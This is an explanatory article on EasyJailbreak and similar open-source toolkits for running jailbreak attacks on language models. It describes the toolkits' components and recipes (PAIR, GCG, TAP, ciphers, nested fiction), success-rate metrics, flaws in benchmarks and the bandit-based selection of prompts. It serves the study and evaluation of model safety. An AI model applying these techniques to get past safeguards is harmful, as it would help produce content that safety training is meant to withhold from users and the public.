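# EasyJailbreak and other open-source jailbreak toolkits from Chinese research groups

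## What a jailbreak is and why researchers wanted shared attack code

EasyJailbreak is an open-source Python toolkit for building and running jailbreak attacks on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A jailbreak attack is an input designed to make a model give an answer that its safety training or filters should prevent. Researchers at Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory released the toolkit in March 2024, when dozens of such attacks were in circulation and nobody had a good way to rank them. Other Chinese groups later released their own toolkits, including Jailbreak Foundry in 2026. These toolkits put many published attacks into one piece of software so that researchers can run them under the same conditions. This raises the questions of whether results did become comparable and whether attacks became easier for people who mean harm.

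### Refusals, attacks and judges

A language model first learns from a vast collection of internet text, some of it unsafe, and developers then train it further to avoid producing unsafe content. Zhang, Pan and Yang (2023) describe the two main methods in *JADE*, a paper on a safety-testing platform from another Fudan laboratory. In supervised fine-tuning, people write suitable responses to unsafe instructions and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns which answers people prefer, and developers use its scores to train the first. A model trained this way tends to decline harmful requests. Many developers also add filters outside the model that screen the user's message or the model's answer.

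Chat models usually refuse harmful requests that are asked plainly. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested commercial models on 388 harmful requests. With nothing added to the requests, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of them and GPT-4 with 8.0%, while Claude 2 and PaLM-2 complied with none. The researchers then added a suffix to each request, made of extra tokens (words or pieces of words) found by a search algorithm. Counting an attack as successful if any of four suffixes worked, the success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4, 66.0% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude 2. These models are long out of date, but the results still illustrate fairly well how a jailbreak can get a model to comply by changing only the text around a harmful request.

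Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, wrote the attacker's task down as a search problem:

$$\text{find } P \in \mathcal{T}^* \text{ subject to } \mathrm{JUDGE}(\mathrm{LLM}(P), G) = \mathrm{True}$$

Here $G$ is the harmful request, $P$ is the prompt that the attacker sends, $\mathcal{T}^*$ is the set of all possible token sequences, and LLM is the target, the model under attack. The judge decides whether the target's answer counts as a successful jailbreak. It may be a rule that looks for stock refusal phrases, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. Many attacks also use an attacker model, a second language model that writes or rewrites the prompts. One model can fill two of these roles. In an example from EasyJailbreak's README, as reproduced by the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, the open model Vicuna-13B is the attacker and GPT-4 is both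 target and judge. The definition includes no separate test for harm, so an attack succeeds whenever the judge returns True, even if the judge is wrong.

Attacks also differ in how much access they need. A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the probability of a given output. A black-box attack uses only the model's answers. GCG, the suffix search by Zou and colleagues, is a white-box method, so they ran it on open models and then tried the resulting suffixes on closed ones. Researchers call this a transfer attack.

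The EasyJailbreak paper sorts attacks into three families. Human-designed prompts are texts that a person writes once and reuses, such as a fictional scene wrapped around the request. Unusual encodings put the request into a form that safety training covered poorly, such as a cipher or a language with few speakers online. Automated prompt optimisation repeatedly changes a prompt to find a version that works, using gradients, an attacker model or another search method.

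### Attack success rate

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, or ASR. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark released a month before EasyJailbreak, define it for a single harmful request $y$ as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

where $g$ is the attack, which produces $N$ prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$; $f_T(x_i)$ is the target model's answer to one of those prompts, cut off after $T$ tokens; and $c$ is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Averaging over all the requests gives the figure that ends up in a paper's abstract.

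Suppose an attack produces two prompts for each of ten requests. The first prompt succeeds on requests 1 to 4 and the second on requests 3 to 7. That makes nine successes in twenty attempts, an ASR of 45%. But a researcher who counts a request as broken when at least one prompt works will report seven out of ten, or 70%, from exactly the same answers. Both conventions are defensible, and the second is the one behind the 86.6% above. (With the best single suffix from the search, the figure for GPT-3.5 was 47.4%.)

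Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the cut-off $T$ could move ASR by up to 30% when the judge matched phrases. Earlier papers had not agreed on a value for $T$.

### The evaluation problem of 2023

Mazeika and colleagues reviewed ten papers on automated and hand-collected attacks, most of them from 2023, and found nine ways of measuring success.

| Attack tested | Harmful requests | Judge |
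|---|---|---|
| Prompts from an attacker model (2022) | One broad behaviour, producing offensive text, plus tasks of other kinds | Classifier for offensive text, plus rules |
| GCG (suffix search) | AdvBench | Phrase matching |
| Persona prompts | 43 categories of harm | GPT-4 |
| Templates from one website | 40 | People |
| PAIR and TAP (attacker model refines prompts) | 50 from AdvBench | GPT-4, shown the request |
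| PAP (persuasion) | 42 | GPT-4, not shown the request |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | AdvBench | Phrase matching; also a GPT model not shown the request |
| GPTFuzzer (rewrites templates) | 100 | Fine-tuned classifier |
| Templates from many sources | 390 | ChatGLM, a Chinese language model |

Five of the other nine papers used GCG as a baseline, but this gave little basis for comparison because they used different requests or different judges. Even two setups with GPT-4 as judge could differ in substance. A judge given the original request can check whether the answer addresses it, but a judge given only the attack prompt has to infer the request from text designed to disguise it. Three of the ten papers tested a single method with no baseline.

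The choice of target model could also affect how attack methods compared. When Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix for 25 requests, GCG reached a 100% success rate on the open model Vicuna-7B, and an older method, AutoPrompt, reached 96%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG reached 88% and AutoPrompt 36%. Testing only on Vicuna would have made the two methods look nearly equal.

Researchers often couldn't settle such questions by rerunning the experiments. As Chao and colleagues complained, many papers withheld their attack prompts, involved closed-source code or relied on commercial models that changed over time. Some of this was reasonable, since authors feared misuse of their prompts. But other researchers then had to rebuild an attack from its written description, and they couldn't be sure whether a poor result came from the attack or from their version of it.

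It also let inflated claims persist. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) examined a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 for an attack that only translated requests into Scots Gaelic. When they tried it, the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They blamed the lack of a standard benchmark, which left each team to invent its own test.

Shared code only partly solves the problem of comparing results. It can standardize how an attack runs and offer everyone the same judges, but users still have to choose the same ones. More than two years after the first toolkits appeared, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that differences in requests, attack selection, judges and scoring rules still make published success rates hard to compare across benchmarks.

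### AdvBench, the nearest thing to a common test

Four of the ten papers in the table took some or all of their requests from AdvBench, and no other request set was used nearly as often. Zou and colleagues built it to test GCG. It contains 500 harmful strings, which the attacker tries to make the model reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions, where any real attempt to comply counts as a success. Later papers that mention AdvBench usually mean the instructions. The released file actually holds 520 of them, as *SEMA* (2026), a paper on attacks spread over several turns of conversation, points out. *SEMA* uses all 520, three years after AdvBench was released.

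AdvBench's faults were known early. A comparison in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) found 24 instructions that were slight variations on asking how to build a bomb, and a lack of requests about many large-scale risks, such as biological weapons. Souly and colleagues also counted 24 and attributed the repetition to a language model having written the requests. They found badly posed items too, including an eco-terrorism plot whose purpose is to damage the environment. In a separate check by Mazeika and colleagues, one member of the team searched Google for answers to 20 randomly chosen requests and found answers to half of them.

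All of these critics were publishing request sets of their own, so they had some interest in finding fault. But anyone can count the bomb requests, and an attack that does well on that topic can add up to 4.6 percentage points to its ASR from what is really a single question. The Google result affects what a success means, because an attacker who gets a chatbot to give information that a Google search would return has gained very little. AdvBench still has some use for comparing two attacks on the same model with the same judge, but these faults make it a poor measure of how dangerous either attack is.

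### EasyJailbreak and its precedents

EasyJailbreak came out around the same time as several related projects. HarmBench and StrongREJECT were released in February 2024. JailbreakBench, by Chao and colleagues, followed in the spring and describes EasyJailbreak as concurrent work. Those three projects focused mostly on fixed requests and better judges, while the Fudan and Shanghai group started from the attack code. The group said that because jailbreak methods differed from one another, the community had no standard framework for implementing them.

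The paper has 21 authors, with Weikang Zhou listed first and Tao Gui, Qi Zhang and Xuanjing Huang last. According to Ecosyste.ms, the code repository dates from 31 January 2024 and has a GPL-3.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify the code as long as they distribute modified versions under the same terms. The group also released a Python package that installs with one command, documentation, a video and a website. It published the raw outputs of 11 attacks on 10 models so that other researchers could inspect the answers behind the success rates, which the EasyJailbreak website lists by attack and by model. The group presented most of this as a collection of other people's methods, rebuilt from their papers as "recipes".

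The design of jailbreak toolkits has a precedent in adversarial text research, which before chatbots studied small edits that fool a language classifier. In one well-known case, replacing "perfect" with "spotless" in a sentence about an actor's performance flips a sentiment classifier from positive to negative. By 2020 every attack had its own repository and every paper used its own data and target models, much as in jailbreak research in 2023. In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) responded by splitting attacks into four components: a goal function that tests for success, a transformation that proposes edits, constraints that rule out invalid edits, and a search method that decides which edits to pursue. They rebuilt 16 published attacks this way and called them attack recipes. A user could turn an existing attack on classifiers into one on translation systems by swapping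 the goal function. A survey the following year, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), organised its whole subject around an extended version of the four components.

By then Fudan had its own toolkit, *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021). It offered 20 general and 60 task-specific ways of altering a text, across 12 language tasks, along with 16 attack recipes built on TextAttack. Six people who wrote *TextFlint*, including Gui, Zhang and Huang, later worked on EasyJailbreak.

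EasyJailbreak's four components, Selector, Mutator, Constraint and Evaluator, closely match the search method, transformation, constraints and goal function that TextAttack used in 2020. Both abstracts also describe building attacks "from combinations of novel and existing components". Yet the EasyJailbreak paper cites neither TextAttack nor TextFlint. EasyJailbreak and TextFlint share six authors, so it would be surprising if the earlier design had no influence, but the paper doesn't acknowledge any, and it is safer to describe both older toolkits as precedents.

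The analogy is limited because success is harder to check for a jailbreak. An attack on a sentiment classifier works when the label flips while the text keeps its meaning, and a program can check the label instantly. A jailbreak prompt can be any text, and a person or a program has to read and assess the free-form answer it produces. TextAttack's goal function could often simply compare labels, whereas EasyJailbreak uses a judge, which can make mistakes.

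## How EasyJailbreak runs an attack

*EasyJailbreak* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides a run into preparation, attack and output. The user first chooses the harmful requests, starting prompts and models. Four kinds of component then carry out the attack, often over several rounds. A Selector chooses which prompts to work on, a Mutator changes them, and a Constraint discards versions that seem bound to fail. The software sends the remaining prompts to the target model, and an Evaluator judges the answers. At the end, the software writes a report.

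### Preparation

EasyJailbreak calls the harmful requests queries. They can come from AdvBench, another set in the toolkit's online collection or the user's own file. The software stores each query in a record called an Instance, which, according to the documentation, also holds material added during the run, such as the target's answers. The software can group records by the prompt they descended from, which helps a researcher trace a successful prompt back to its starting point.

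A seed is a starting prompt with a gap for the request, for example "[FICTIONAL SCENE] [REQUEST]". Users can load seed templates from earlier papers, have a language model write some, or generate random tokens. A search algorithm can improve a random seed even though it is gibberish to a human reader.

A run uses up to three models: the target, an attacker model and a judge. Each can be an open model on the user's hardware or a commercial model that the software reaches over the internet. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4 attacks Vicuna-13B and judges the answers.

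The user can also change how long an attack searches. GPTFuzzer, which rewrites jailbreak templates, has separate limits on queries, successes, refusals and rounds. Each limit is 100 by default, and the attack stops when it reaches any one of them. These limits affect ASR as well as cost, since an attack that makes more attempts is more likely to find a prompt that works.

### The attack loop

The README, in the copy at Ecosyste.ms, splits the attack stage into a mutation process, which prepares prompts, and an inference process, which tries them on the target. In simplified form, the two make up this loop:

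```
for each harmful request:
    pool = seeds
    repeat until success or a limit:

        # mutation
        parents    = Selector(pool)
        candidates = Mutator(parents)
        candidates = Constraint(candidates)

        # inference
        answers = Target(candidates)
        scores  = Evaluator(request, answers)

        add candidates and their scores to pool

report ASR, perplexity and a log for each request
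```

The README's introduction lists the constraint step before mutation, but in the README's fuller description and in the paper, the filter acts on the Mutator's output. Filtering after mutation removes prompts that are unlikely to work before they reach the target, which may charge for every query. It also adds model calls, because all three Constraints in the toolkit use a language model to check the candidates.

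Suppose a user has one request and three seeds, A, B and C. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 9, and the user counts 8 or more as a success. The scores in this example are invented.

| Step | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks | Seed A, seed B | A2 |
| Mutator produces | A1, A2, B1, B2 | A2a, A2b |
| Constraint discards | B2, as off topic | Nothing |
| Target receives, with [REQUEST] filled in | A1, A2, B1 | A2a, A2b |
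| Evaluator's scores | A1: 2, A2: 5, B1: 0 | A2a: 4, A2b: 9 |
| Outcome | Continue | Success, stop |

In round 1 the Selector has no scores, so a random pick is as good as any. By round 2, A2's score is a reason to select it, even though A2 failed. Seed C is never tried, and a Selector that always took the highest score might never choose it. Some of the toolkit's Selectors therefore also pick seeds that have rarely been used.

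The judge's scores both decide the result and guide the search. If the judge had wrongly given A2 a 5 for a polite refusal, round 2 would have worked from a bad prompt. A mistaken 9 would have ended the run and been reported as a success. Some of EasyJailbreak's judges return only success or failure. With one of those, A1, A2 and B1 would all have tied, and the Selector would have had no near miss to follow up.

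### The report

When the loop stops, the user gets a success rate, a perplexity figure and a log of the prompts, answers and judgments for each request. The log is probably the most useful output for other researchers, because they can apply a different judge to the same answers without running the attack again.

EasyJailbreak's documentation describes the ASR metric as a count of successful and failed attacks in the results. The example above has an ASR of 100% if the results contain one entry per request, or 20% if they contain one entry per prompt.

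Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Ordinary prose scores low and strings of unrelated tokens score high. Zhou and colleagues describe the figure in the report as the perplexity of the responses. In the documentation, however, the metric averages over the final attack prompts, using a small GPT-2 model. The two would tell a researcher quite different things. High perplexity in a prompt suggests that a simple filter could catch the attack, while high perplexity in an answer suggests that the target produced nonsense.

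### The twelve recipes

A recipe is a published attack that the EasyJailbreak team has packaged with its components and default settings. The user supplies the requests and models. According to the *Attacker Module* section of EasyJailbreak's documentation, several recipes draw on the original researchers' code. Using that code lowers the risk of misreading a paper, but it also makes those recipes less independent as checks on the original results.

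The paper's abstract gives the number of attacks as 11, but its component table has 12. In simplified form, with a dash where a recipe has no such component, the table looks like this:

| Recipe | Selector | Mutator | Constraint | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | Random choice | Six ways of rewriting | Drops harmless prompts | Model gives a verdict |
| GPTFuzzer | Five alternatives | Six ways of rewriting | – | Trained classifier |
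| ICA | – | – | – | Phrase matching |
| AutoDAN | – | Rephrasing, synonyms, mixing two prompts | – | Phrase matching |
| PAIR | – | Attacker model revises from past attempts | – | Model gives a score |
| JailBroken | – | Twelve encodings and other disguises | – | Model gives a verdict |
| Cipher | – | Four ciphers | – | Model gives a verdict |
| DeepInception | – | Nested fictional scenes | – | Model gives a verdict |
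| MultiLingual | – | Translation | – | Model gives a verdict |
| GCG | Lowest loss | Token changes guided by gradients | – | Match with expected opening |
| TAP | Highest scores | Attacker model revises | Drops off-topic prompts | Model gives a score |
| CodeChameleon | – | Four ways of scrambling the request | – | Model gives a verdict as a score |

Only four recipes use a Selector, and only two use a Constraint. ReNeLLM and TAP are the only ones with all four components. However, the README's version of the table, in a copy from August 2025, lists no Selector for ReNeLLM, which leaves three recipes with a Selector and only TAP with all four components. TAP is the only recipe that Zhou and colleagues left out of their published tests, so their benchmark of 11 attacks included at most one that used all four.

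DeepInception and MultiLingual each consist of one transformation and a judge. JailBroken, Cipher and CodeChameleon offer several transformations but also lack a selector and a filter. ICA has only a judge.

The table also shows that the attacks share Evaluators much more than Mutators. Five recipes use the same model-based verdict as their Evaluator, and another three use the same model-based score. The paper and the README name 36 Mutators, but only three (a change of style, a rephrasing and a crossover of two prompts) appear in more than one recipe. Translation is arguably a fourth, since GPTFuzzer and MultiLingual list it under slightly different names. Researchers can still use any of these Mutators in a new attack, which was much of the design's purpose, but the published attacks had fewer interchangeable parts than the design might suggest.

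The table leaves out parts of some attacks, however. AutoDAN is a genetic search, so it has to choose which prompts survive into the next generation. It does this with roulette-wheel selection, but the function is part of AutoDAN's own code, so the Selector column is empty. ICA (In-Context Attack) consists of placing examples of compliance before the harmful request, and the table has no column for this. MultiLingual also includes a function that translates the target's answer back into English, which belongs to none of the four component types.

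The list of recipes seems to have changed little after the paper. No new attacks appear in the release notes collected by Safety CLI, a service that checks Python packages for vulnerabilities. The notes cover a first release, a fix for inconsistent file naming and a version that merged three contributions from other developers. The copy of the README lists the same 12 recipes as the paper, and its last recorded update to the repository is from March 2025. The documentation covers 11 recipe classes and omits CodeChameleon.

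### PAIR, GCG and Cipher side by side

PAIR, GCG and Cipher all fit into the table, but they run very differently.

PAIR, introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), relies on an attacker model that works in a chat format. After each failure, the attacker can use the whole history of the attack, including its earlier prompts and the judge's assessments, to refine its next prompt. EasyJailbreak treats this rewriting as a Mutator called HistoricalInsight. By default, the recipe runs five parallel streams for five rounds each, so it sends the target at most 25 prompts per request. PAIR doesn't need a Selector because the streams don't compete with one another.

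GCG needs a model's weights to compute gradients, which it uses at each step to find promising replacements for individual tokens in a suffix. It tests a random sample of these replacements and keeps the version with the lowest loss. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to begin its answer with a chosen phrase of agreement. Zou and colleagues targeted that opening phrase because a model that starts by agreeing tends to carry on and answer. In EasyJailbreak, the Mutator proposes the token changes, and the Selector then picks the version with the lowest loss. Because the loss already guides the search, the Evaluator only checks whether the answer starts with the expected words.

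By default, GCG runs for up to 500 rounds and samples 512 changes in each, which gives up to 256,000 candidates for one request. It runs these candidates through a white-box model. EasyJailbreak calls this the "attack model", the same label it gives to the model that writes PAIR's prompts, but in GCG the model only supplies gradients and losses. The target is set separately and can be a different model, which allows transfer attacks.

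Cipher applies four fixed encodings to every request, adds a description of the model's role and some encoded examples, and sends the resulting prompts. A judge then evaluates the answers. The loop runs only once because no model improves the prompts and no score feeds into a later round. For an attack like this, the toolkit is mainly a convenience, since it provides the same request files, model connections, judges and logs as for every other recipe.

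These structural differences clearly affect running time. In the 2024 tests, Zhou and colleagues reported 764.4 hours for the group of five prompt-optimisation recipes on Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that attacks built on a human-written prompt took the least time.

### Attacks that suit the design

The four components work best for attacks that produce many versions of a text prompt and can score each version separately. TAP, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, is the clearest example. EasyJailbreak's documentation describes it as an extension of PAIR with four phases, and these correspond closely to the components:

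- Branching: the attacker model writes several variants of each surviving prompt (Mutator).
- First pruning: a model removes variants that have drifted off topic (Constraint).
- Query and assessment: the target answers and a judge scores the answers (Evaluator).
- Second pruning: only the highest-scoring prompts survive (Selector).

With the default width of ten prompts and four variants of each, a round can produce 40 candidates before pruning. The cycle has the same steps as the README's loop but starts at a different point. The component table shows that TAP and PAIR both use an attacker model and the same kind of judge, and that TAP adds a filter and a selection rule. A researcher could measure the filter's contribution by removing it and running the attack again.

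PAIR can serve as a starting point for other attacks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on PAIR, calls it "a general red teaming template", where red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Attacks that fit this template all have an attacker model, a target and feedback between them. EasyJailbreak covers a wider range of attacks, including GCG and Cipher, partly by letting recipes leave components out.

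Someone adding a new attack also has to decide which part of it belongs in which component. *Paper2Skill* (2026), a paper on turning jailbreak research into reusable evaluation software, notes that frameworks such as EasyJailbreak leave this work to people who understand the method. The work can be awkward. ICA and MultiLingual, for example, each have an important step that fits none of the four components.

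Later research suggests that most attacks don't use the complete loop. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) sort attacks by how they search for a prompt. Single-pass attacks construct one prompt and stop, while sampling attacks draw several candidates and keep the best. Stateful attacks adapt using their own records without consulting the target, and victim-in-the-loop attacks revise their prompts in response to the target's answers. According to the slides for *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), 16 of the 30 attacks the group rebuilt are single-pass, five are sampling, three are stateful and six, or a fifth, are victim-in-the-loop. The group included only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, so these shares may not hold for jailbreak research in general. Half of EasyJailbreak's own recipes (JailBroken, Cipher, DeepInception, MultiLingual, CodeChameleon and ICA)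 also prepare their prompts without any search.

### Dialogue, agents, images and defences

PAIR runs for several rounds, but it isn't a multi-turn attack in the usual sense because the target receives each new prompt as a fresh message. Only the attacker model has access to earlier attempts. In a multi-turn attack, the target takes part in one continuing conversation, which may begin with harmless questions and gradually approach the real request. The two are easy to confuse. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), on a later toolkit from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists PAIR as multi-turn in its introduction and single-turn in its table of methods.

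Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write the target's answer at turn $t$ as

$$r_t=\mathcal{M}(q_t\mid H_{t-1})$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the target model, $q_t$ is the attacker's latest message and $H_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far. A single-turn attack has no $H_{t-1}$, so the prompt alone contains everything that the attacker has told the target. Once there is a history, the same message can succeed in one conversation and fail in another, and a score for the message by itself means little.

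To handle this, Zhang and colleagues divide an attack into five parts. Evaluation corresponds to EasyJailbreak's Evaluator. Prompt generation, which writes the next message in the conversation, and prompt refinement, which repairs a message that failed, would both have to be Mutators. The other two parts, strategy and flow control, have no obvious counterpart in EasyJailbreak. A strategy sets the overall course of the conversation, such as a sequence of topics. Flow control determines after each answer whether to continue, retry the current turn, go back to an earlier one or stop.

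EasyJailbreak's loop would have trouble with such an attack even if someone added a conversation history. Suppose the first two turns are harmless by design and the third contains the request. A judge that compares each answer with the request might score them 0, 1 and 9. A Selector that follows the scores would probably drop the conversation after the first turn, because a useful opening scores as low as a failed attack. A developer could write a recipe that bypasses the Selector and manages the whole conversation itself, but then most of the attack would not use the shared components.

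*AJAR* (2026), a paper on adaptive attacks, credits EasyJailbreak with improving modularity but says that its control flow, meaning the order of the steps and the conditions for repeating them, is still mostly fixed in code. The documentation supports this, since recipes have their own attack functions. The README's example of a custom attack selects a template, translates a request and sends one prompt, without a loop, so users who want one have to write it themselves. Adaptive attacks need more flexible control flow because they may keep several branches of a conversation, return to an abandoned one and rewrite only part of it.

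Attacks that use several cooperating agents pose the same difficulty. In X-Teaming, for example, separate agents plan the attack, carry it out and improve it. EasyJailbreak provides for one attacker model, and its components exchange prompts and scores rather than plans or messages between agents. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the whole attack as a single module, alongside modules for the target, the requests, the judge, the metrics and the overall coordination. An attack can then involve any number of agents or turns. Fang and colleagues similarly require every attack to follow a common interface but don't prescribe its internal parts. Both designs accommodate more kinds of attack, but they don't by themselves let a researcher replace one attack's filter with another's.

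Wang and colleagues also rated EasyJailbreak against nine other toolkits, including their own, OpenRT, to which they gave the highest rating in every column. They classed EasyJailbreak as text-only, single-turn and low in configurability. The first two labels match EasyJailbreak's documentation. The third seems harsh, since they define "low" as hard-coded and users can change settings such as PAIR's number of rounds when they start a recipe.

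Images pose a less fundamental problem. An attacker can alter an image, discard versions with visible damage, show the rest to a model and judge its answers, so the four roles still apply. But EasyJailbreak's seeds, Mutators and filters all handle text, so a developer would have to extend most of them.

EasyJailbreak has no separate component for defences. Because the toolkit accepts custom models, a user can test a protected model by wrapping the model and its filter together as the target. This works for a single test, but the toolkit has no common way to add the same defence to several models or compare several defences against one attack. The closest feature is a Constraint that discards prompts with high perplexity. The documentation explains that some models reject such prompts, so an attacker can save queries by discarding them first.

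## How EasyJailbreak selects, changes and filters prompts

Each query to a target model takes time or money, so an attack with dozens of seeds needs a rule for choosing which seed to try next. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. The gambler can keep playing the machine that has paid best so far (exploitation) or play a less-tried machine to learn more about its odds (exploration).

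In a jailbreak attack, each seed corresponds to one of the gambler's slot machines and each query to a play. The comparison is loose because the Mutator rewrites a seed before the target receives it, so a seed's record measures how well its rewritten versions do. The pool of seeds can also grow during a run, while the gambler's set of machines is fixed.

Most of EasyJailbreak's bandit rules come from GPTFuzzer, an attack by researchers at Northwestern University and the Chinese company Ant Group. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) models the attack on fuzz testing, in which programmers feed a program many altered inputs to find bugs. GPTFuzzer starts with 77 jailbreak templates that people had shared online. In each round, it rewrites one template, tests the new version on the target model and adds it to the pool if a fine-tuned classifier classifies the response as a successful jailbreak.

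### Random choice, round-robin and UCB

The two simplest rules ignore results. Random choice gives each of $K$ seeds a probability of $1/K$, and round-robin goes through the seeds in order and then starts again. UCB, short for upper confidence bound, gives each seed a score and picks the highest:

$$\mathrm{UCB}_i=\bar r_i+c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_i}}$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is the seed's average reward, $n_i$ is the number of times the Selector has chosen it, and $N$ is the number of trials so far. The second term is a bonus for seeds with few trials. The constant $c$ sets the size of the bonus and is 1 by default, according to the *Selector Module* part of EasyJailbreak's documentation.

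Suppose a run has made 30 trials with three seeds, and $c$ is 1:

| Seed | Successes | Success rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 1.18 |
| B | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 0.92 | 1.30 |
| C | 0 of 2 | 0 | 1.84 | 1.84 |

UCB chooses C, even though it failed both times it was tried, because two failures are weak evidence that it will never work. A rule that always chose the highest success rate would stay with A. If C keeps failing, its bonus shrinks. After three more failures, C scores 1.18 and B scores 1.31, so UCB chooses B for the next query.

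The formula in the GPTFuzzer paper divides by $n_i+1$ instead of $n_i$, which avoids dividing by zero for an untried seed. With $c=1$, this version still picks C. With $c=0.5$, it picks A, which scores 0.88, compared with 0.81 for B and 0.75 for C. The same 30 results can therefore lead to different choices depending on $c$, a setting the user may never look at.

### EXP3

EXP3 (exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation) chooses at random but gives better seeds higher odds. Zhou and colleagues credit EasyJailbreak's version to GPTFuzzer, although the GPTFuzzer paper doesn't describe it. The rule does appear in PandaGuard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.attacks.gptfuzzer_attack.fuzzer.selection*, part of a later Chinese toolkit:

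$$p_i=(1-\gamma)\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}+\frac{\gamma}{K},\qquad w_i\leftarrow w_i\exp\left(-\frac{\alpha\,\ell_i}{K\,p_i}\right)$$

The first equation gives the probability of choosing seed $i$. Every seed starts with a weight $w_i$ of 1, and $\gamma$ sets the small share of choices made uniformly at random. After a trial, the second equation lowers the chosen seed's weight according to $\ell_i$, the share of its prompts that failed. Dividing by $p_i$ makes a result count for more when its seed was unlikely to be chosen, which compensates for such seeds having fewer trials.

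PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.modules.mcts.EXP3Score* recommends EXP3 for adversarial settings and for rewards that change over time. EXP3 could therefore suit a test of a commercial model whose developer updates it during the test.

However, the default settings penalize failure heavily. EasyJailbreak and PandaGuard both use $\gamma=0.05$ and $\alpha=25$. Every $p_i$ starts at $1/K$, so under PandaGuard's rule one complete failure at the start multiplies a seed's weight by $e^{-25}$, or about one 70-billionth. In a pool of 76 seeds, the default for EasyJailbreak's GPTFuzzer recipe, that seed's chance of selection would drop from 1.3% to below 0.1%. Under UCB, the same failure would count as very little evidence.

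### MCTS-Explore

Yu and colleagues worried that UCB would find one successful template early and keep rewriting its descendants. Their alternative, MCTS-Explore, adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method that organises options as a branching tree and spends most of its effort on promising branches. The original seeds sit just below the root, and each successful rewrite becomes a child of the template it came from. A round has four steps:

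1. Starting at the root, move to the child with the highest score, and repeat until reaching a template without children.
2. After each move, stop early with probability $p$ and use the current template. Without this step, the search could never return to a template that already has children.
3. Rewrite the chosen template and test the result on the target.
4. Update the average reward and visit count of every template on the path. If the rewrite succeeded, add it to the tree.

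The score is UCB applied to a branch:

$$\mathrm{UCT}(v)=\bar r_v+c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n_{\mathrm{parent}}}{n_v+1}}$$

where $n_v$ and $n_{\mathrm{parent}}$ count visits to the template and to its parent. To keep the search from following one line of descent too far, a successful rewrite on a path of length $d$ earns a reduced reward:

$$r'=\max(r-\alpha d,\ \beta)$$

*LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the version of the work published at USENIX Security, sets $\alpha=0.1$, $\beta=0.2$ and $p=0.1$. A rewrite that succeeds on 18 of 20 requests has a reward of 0.9, and a path of length 3 reduces it to 0.6.

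The minimum reward $\beta$ can give weak and strong templates the same score. With a penalty of 0.3, a template that works on 5% of requests and one that works on 50% both get 0.2. PandaGuard multiplies the reward by a depth factor instead of subtracting a penalty, so with a factor of 0.7 the same two templates would get 0.035 and 0.35. Two toolkits that both offer "MCTS-Explore" can therefore favour different templates after identical results. The effect on final success rates may be small, since performance in the 2024 experiments was fairly stable when $\alpha$ ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 and $\beta$ from 0 to 0.5.

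*AgentVigil* (2025) extends the approach beyond chatbots, using a similar tree with UCB scores to test AI agents against malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

### Selection by score or loss

EasyJailbreak's other two Selectors rank prompts directly. SelectBasedOnScores, which comes from TAP, keeps a set number of prompts with the highest scores, usually from a judge model. ReferenceLossSelector, which needs a white-box model, keeps the prompt that gives the lowest loss on a reference answer $y$ of $m$ tokens:

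$$L(x)=-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})$$

In GCG, $y$ is the opening phrase of agreement. If a change to the prompt $x$ doubles the probability of that phrase, the loss falls by about 0.69, but the model may still refuse.

Neither rule has an exploration bonus. Both discard weaker prompts, including any that would have done well after another round of changes.

### When exploration pays

Yu and colleagues compared selection rules on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 100 requests and a limit of 50,000 queries. They tested each new template on all 100 requests, so the limit allowed about 500 templates. The 2023 and 2024 papers used different requests, and the 2024 figures are averages over five runs.

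| Selector | Best template, 2023 | Best five, 2023 | Best template, 2024 | Best five, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37% | 55% | 34.3% | 55.5% |
| Round-robin | 29% | 59% | 29.2% | 56.6% |
| UCB | 55% | 81% | 53.8% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary tree search | – | – | 50.2% | 78.4% |
| MCTS-Explore | 60% | 87% | 57.8% | 85.0% |

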